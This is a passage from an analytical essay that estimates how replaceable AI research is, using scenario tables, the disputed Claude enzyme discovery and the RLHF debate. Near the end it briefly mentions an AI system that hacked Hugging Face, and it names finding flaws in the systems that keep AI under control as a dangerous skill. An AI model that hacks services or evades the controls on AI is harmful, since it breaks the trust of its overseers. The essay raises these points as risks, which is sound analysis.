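It is harder to say whether a discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 had a duplicate. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company said that Claude had made it with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA data for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them down to 20 candidates for people to read about. One candidate came from viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene was next to a long series of DNA repeats that resembles part of the gene-editing system CRISPR.

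Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same system for four years. His team had regularly used Claude in this work but had not published its results. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He suspects that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests, though he doesn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to records of that input, according to Anadolu Ajansı (2026).

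If the two discoveries were independent, this is a duplicate that counts would normally miss, because hardly anyone would have known about the Copenhagen work without Anthropic's announcement. Claude's lead would then be the time until Mestre's team published, which could have been long, given that four years had already passed. Mestre's finding turned out to be replaceable with less than a day of searching, once someone had set enough agents to search the right kind of enzyme.

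If the search did draw on Mestre's work, it was not a duplicate, so it is not evidence of how soon anyone else would have found the system. Outsiders can't tell whether it did while the Copenhagen results remain unpublished. Either way, only the first step, finding the system, may have been duplicated. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Recul quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London as saying that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

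### Ideas that waited for years

Other AI ideas did not quickly attract competitors, even after publication. Yann LeCun and colleagues used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but the design did not dominate image recognition until AlexNet in 2012. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixture-of-experts in 1991, but it became useful for large language models only after a team at Google scaled it up in 2017.

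Finding either idea a year earlier would probably have changed little, because the computers and data that made it valuable didn't exist yet. The people who later showed that it worked at scale had more influence on when others could use it. For such ideas, one should estimate separately how much sooner the proposal and the successful test each happened because of the people behind them, since a proposal can come decades early and still have almost no effect on when anyone benefits.

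The Chinchilla result was different because the means to find it already existed. Any company that trained large models could have checked OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size, but the correction took two years. One discovery in two years suggests a rate of about 0.5 a year across all these companies, though a single event is very weak evidence. At that rate, the correction might have taken another two years if the Chinchilla team had not done the work.

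More compute would have made up for the missing result sooner. With compute growing fivefold a year, making up for a 3.7-fold saving takes about ten months. Allowing for both rediscovery and compute growth, the expected advance is about eight months. This estimate depends little on the rate of rediscovery. If the rate were only 0.1 a year, the advance would still be just over nine months, because compute growth would make up for the missing result within about ten months anyway.

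## How replaceable research would be in each scenario

Slower compute growth makes it harder to replace an idea with a larger training run, but automated researchers make it easier for someone else to find the same idea. An invented example compares the two effects in different scenarios.

Suppose a university researcher develops a training method that makes models check their own work. Models trained this way report their mistakes more honestly and need only a third of the training compute to reach a given capability. Today, if the researcher hadn't found the method, another group would have found it a year later on average.

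More compute and other software improvements could also make up for the lost efficiency, but only rediscovery can replace the gain in honesty.

| Case | Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of other software efficiency | Rate at which others find the method | Efficiency arrives sooner by | Honesty arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fast | 5 times | 3 times | 1 a year | 4 months | 1 year |
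| Compute slows, software progress holds | 1.5 times | 3 times | 2 a year | 5 months | 6 months |
| Both slow | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1 in four years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Proposals plentiful, experiments scarce | 1.5 times | 9 times | 2 a year | 3 months | 6 months |
| Everything speeds up | 1.5 times | 59,000 times | 10 a year | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |

The rates of rediscovery are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for AI research. In four of the cases, the rate rises or falls with software progress. In the second case, it doubles because more researchers are looking for ideas.

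### Compute keeps growing fast

At today's pace, compute growth and other software improvements take about five months to match a threefold saving. In two cases out of three, that would happen before a rival found the method.

The rate of rediscovery therefore hardly matters for efficiency. Even if others would find the method only once in ten years, the advance would be just under five months. The advance would be longer if the saving grew with scale. If the saving grew as fast as the Transformer's did, larger runs alone would take about a year to catch up instead of eight months.

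### Compute slows and software progress holds

If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, compute alone would take 2.7 years to make up for the missing efficiency, which is the best argument that ideas will matter more. But other software improvements would still triple efficiency every year, so the wait would be about nine months.

The wait also gives rivals more time to find the method, and there may be more of them. If Sutskever is right that the field is returning to research, people who now work on scaling will start looking for new methods. Without these extra researchers, the efficiency advance would be six months, compared with four when compute grew fast. If they double the rate of rediscovery, the advance falls to just under five months, and at 2.5 times today's rate it returns to four. Ideas could therefore matter more in total even as each one becomes easier to replace.

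Extra researchers probably won't spread out evenly, though. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020 and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier work. For example, Turing and Church both reformulated Gödel's results in 1936 and 1937. A few groups were very large, whereas group sizes would have clustered around an average if every discovery had the same chance of being duplicated. Three other collections of multiple discoveries showed the same pattern. The groups are a loose measure of duplication, because two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery. But the pattern suggests that newcomers would mostly join popular topics, leaving an unfashionable idea about as hard to replace as before.

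### Both slow

Tested ideas are hardest to replace if software progress slows in proportion to compute. Companies then need 19 months to make up for the missing efficiency, and rivals find the method only a quarter as often because they can run fewer tests.

By contrast, a model could probably have written something similar to an untested proposal on a busy topic. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 proposals based on each of 30 recent papers. Of the 3,000 proposals, 407 contained a contribution that was missing from earlier related papers but appeared in papers published after March 2026, too late for the model to have seen them in training. An AI model did the matching, and the topics were busy, with at least 50 later papers citing each of the 30.

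The scarce skill would instead be choosing which ideas to test. Suppose the self-checking method is one of 96 equally plausible proposals. A field that can test four a month finds it after about a year on average. If slower compute growth cuts that to one a month, the search takes about four years. A 97th proposal wouldn't shorten the search, but a researcher who can narrow the list to twelve, with the right one among them, would save 42 months, compared with about ten before the slowdown. Cutting the testing rate to a quarter therefore makes good choices four times as valuable in time saved.

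There is some evidence that experts couldn't easily replace such a researcher. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers' scores had almost no relation to how far a paper later redirected research, and rejected papers did as well on this measure as accepted ones. The measure relies on citations between ICLR papers and gives low scores to some celebrated papers, so it may miss something the reviewers saw. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is sound, which is separate from whether it will change the field.

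### Proposals become plentiful but experiments stay scarce

If automated researchers made rivals find the method ten times as often, the researcher's one-year advance would shrink to about five weeks. If a shortage of experiments meant rivals found it only twice as often, the advance would shrink to six months. Unlimited labour would likewise at most double research effort if labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. People who doubt that labour can readily substitute for compute should therefore expect human research to stay much harder to replace than they would guess from the number of AI proposals.

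Even when an AI agent is given the right idea, it may fail to make it work. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5 five research problems from published papers, with 12 hours and $10 of model use for each run. The agent beat the best existing method in one run out of 15. In a second test, the agent also received a short description of the idea that had worked. The hint raised its score on one problem from 49% to 83% of the published result, but the agent didn't match the published result on any of the five. On another problem, the agent understood the idea and planned to use it, but its program produced none of the data it needed.

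GPT-5 is more than a year old, and agents have since become much better engineers, so the remaining limit may be chips. A company short of chips would gain much more from evidence that a promising method works at scale than from another description of the method.

### Everything speeds up

In the last case, software progress is ten times as fast as today, and effective compute grows by nearly five orders of magnitude in a year. This is close to the explosion that Davidson gave a 10 to 40% chance.

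The researcher's work brings the honesty method only five weeks sooner, but those five weeks contain as much software progress as a year does now. The contribution hardly matters in calendar time, but it is as hard to replace as before when measured by how many generations of models would have gone without the method.

The right measure depends on who is using it. A company judging whether its next model will be honest should count generations. Calendar time is more useful for lawmakers, courts and people who check results by hand, because they work in weeks and months. Most of them can do little with an extra five weeks.

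The two effects cancel only if rivals also find this method ten times as often. If they found it only twice as often while everything else ran ten times as fast, the six-month advance would equal five years of software progress at today's pace. An idea that AI systems were slow to find could then matter far more than any idea does now.

### If AI systems share blind spots

If automated researchers find half of all ideas ten times as often as people do now but don't help find the other half, the average advance is more than six months. Almost all of that comes from the ideas they don't help find. If they found every idea ten times as often, the average would be five weeks.

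People might also stop looking for those ideas if they let AI systems choose their topics. If that halved the rate at which people found an unusual idea, whoever found it would bring it forward by two years instead of one. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports a small pilot in which 24 researchers each received an AI-generated research direction. Four of them, in two pairs, received one that repeated another's. Both pairs were steered towards measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, which was already a popular theme.

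Other evidence points to shared gaps. In Tang and Yang's study, AI ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the following year's papers, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so better models won't necessarily share fewer blind spots.

However, an idea that models seem to miss may just be one they rarely produce. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but 37 different comparisons appeared, many of them in answers that offered several. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes runs of one research agent that started from the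 same point but settled on different approaches and got very different scores.

An idea that turns up once in a thousand proposals will turn up about a hundred times in a hundred thousand, but it is less certain that anyone will test it. If experiments are scarce, AI systems must choose among those proposals, and models that make similar mistakes may all reject the same good one. These shared mistakes would therefore make unusual ideas harder to replace when experiments are scarce than when a company can test almost everything.

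A researcher can cheaply check how replaceable an idea is by asking several models for a few hundred proposals on the same problem. If the idea keeps appearing, rivals probably have it too. If it never appears, it may be hard to replace, or it may be a bad idea.

### A leading company and an outside researcher

The university researcher publishes the method, so every company can use it, but some may have it already. If there is an even chance that the leading company already uses it in secret, publication brings the most capable models forward by half as much on average, which in the first case means two months instead of four. The company's rivals still gain the full benefit, so publication may mainly help them catch up.

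If experiments are scarce, a leading company's discoveries become harder to replace because few others can repeat its large tests. An outsider with a few chips can contribute good judgment and small experiments, but someone else must confirm that the results hold at scale. Anthropic already has more ideas than it can pursue, so an outside proposal would have to compete with many others.

Automated researchers could widen this difference if only the leading company had good ones. That company might find the university researcher's method within five weeks, while everyone else would still take a year to find the company's. The company could then replace outsiders' research much more easily than outsiders could replace the company's.

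Outsiders do better on problems that companies have little reason to work on. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* applies this to AI safety, arguing that work a company would produce within a couple of months anyway is worth much less to a funder than work on treaty verification or ambitious research with no commercial use.

### Safety research that may speed up capabilities

The self-checking method makes models more honest but also speeds up the development of more capable models, which is a problem for a researcher who cares about safety. People often defend such work by saying that someone else would have found it anyway.

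The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defends having worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argues that simpler methods worked nearly as well commercially, and that it was increasingly certain that others would develop RLHF. His "wild" guess is that his work there, including some on early language models, brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

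One critic replied that if RLHF was inevitable, developing it for safety had achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." Both have a point, since the more replaceable research is, the less harm and the less good it does.

The next table shows this for the self-checking method. It considers a future model that companies would reach using the method after effective compute grows another 15-fold, which would take one year at today's pace. The third column shows the benefit, which is the chance that this model would have lacked the method without the researcher. The last column shows the harm, which is how much sooner the model arrives, averaged over the cases where others have found the method and those where they haven't.

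| Case | Time until the model | Chance nobody else has the method by then | Model arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing fast | 1 year | 37% | 6 weeks |
| Compute slows, software progress holds | 1.8 years | 3% | 4 days |
| Both slow | 4 years | 37% | 6 months |
| Proposals plentiful, experiments scarce | 1 year | 12% | 2 weeks |
| Everything speeds up | 12 weeks | 9% | 2 days |

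The defence is strongest in the second case, where the researcher does almost no harm or good. It is weakest when both slow, because the researcher brings the model six months closer. But six months out of four years and six weeks out of one year are both about an eighth.

In every case, shortening the wait by 1% comes with a three-to-five-percentage-point increase in the chance that the model has the method. The scenario therefore changes how much the decision to publish matters, but has much less effect on whether publishing is a good idea.

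#### Whether small accelerations grow

The essay *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* disputes the defence, arguing that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. For a few years, for example, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew that models do better when asked to reason step by step. This is a good reason to doubt that rediscovery rates are always high.

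The essay also argues that small early steps have large effects later because progress compounds. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow even if progress is exponential, because a researcher saves only the time everyone else would have needed to make the same progress, and that head start never gets longer. The commenter is right, and the same holds whenever the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has advanced.

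A head start can grow if it changes something else, such as how much people invest. Much of the argument over RLHF was about this effect. One commenter thought that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that RLHF was the main reason for its success. Someone who replied accepted that the extra investment might be 2 to 5% of the total, and guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. Christiano's estimate of a few days is plausible only if a similar product would have succeeded without RLHF. As evidence against this, his critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved too badly to sell.

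The essay's other objection is that if every safety researcher accepted a small acceleration, the total would be large. A hundred researchers who each brought powerful AI three days closer would together bring it about ten months closer, if their gains didn't overlap. But Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who sped up AI the most, so a typical safety researcher would speed it up much less. Still, the objection shows that a few days is not a negligible harm for one person to do.

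#### When the harm and the benefit differ in replaceability

The balance changes more if others would find one of the method's effects sooner than the other. Suppose compute keeps growing fast and the harm stays at six weeks.

If companies' own safety teams found two other ways a year to make models equally honest, the chance that the future model would have lacked such a method would fall from 37% to 5%. If rivals usually found ways to match the efficiency but not the honesty, so that a method for honesty appeared only once every four years, the chance would rise to 78%. A researcher can therefore reasonably say that the harm is replaceable and the benefit isn't, provided they can explain why others would pursue one and not the other.

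Companies' interest in safety can change quickly. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that they have had stronger commercial reasons to invest in it since an AI system hacked Hugging Face. So safety methods that customers will pay for have become easier to replace. The essay adds that preventing small incidents could reduce the pressure on companies and governments to act, though it calls its model simplified.

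A more recent debate is about efforts to make AI better at the kinds of reasoning that safety research needs. The post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that supporters of these efforts make three claims that are hard to reconcile: that progress would be easy, that this reasoning overlaps with general capabilities, and that companies have already made the easy general gains.

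A reply to the post uses a counterexample to argue that an area can be neglected even if it overlaps with one that everybody works on. A speaker of Ainu, a language with few living speakers, could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu. That skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but the speaker would do little to improve how models debate ethics in English.

The same reply argues that general research skills are a small worry because companies are already trying so hard to improve them. It says the bigger worry is dangerous skills that nobody else is trying to teach, such as finding flaws in the systems that keep AI under control. The defence fails for these skills because nobody else would have produced the harm soon.

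Automated researchers make it more important to judge all work that AI could take over by the same standard. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* points out that OpenAI's alignment team mainly plans to hand its work over to AI systems. So anyone who dismisses other work because AI will soon be able to do it should also discount today's safety research.

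The discount needn't be equal, though. Suppose everything speeds up and automated researchers find the efficiency gain ten times as often, but are no better than people at finding ways to make models honest. Then the chance that the future model would have lacked the method rises from 9% to 79%, while the harm stays at two days. This would be the best situation for a human safety researcher. It is plausible for problems where success is hard to measure, but less so for deception or flattery, where Anthropic's agents have already outperformed experienced researchers.
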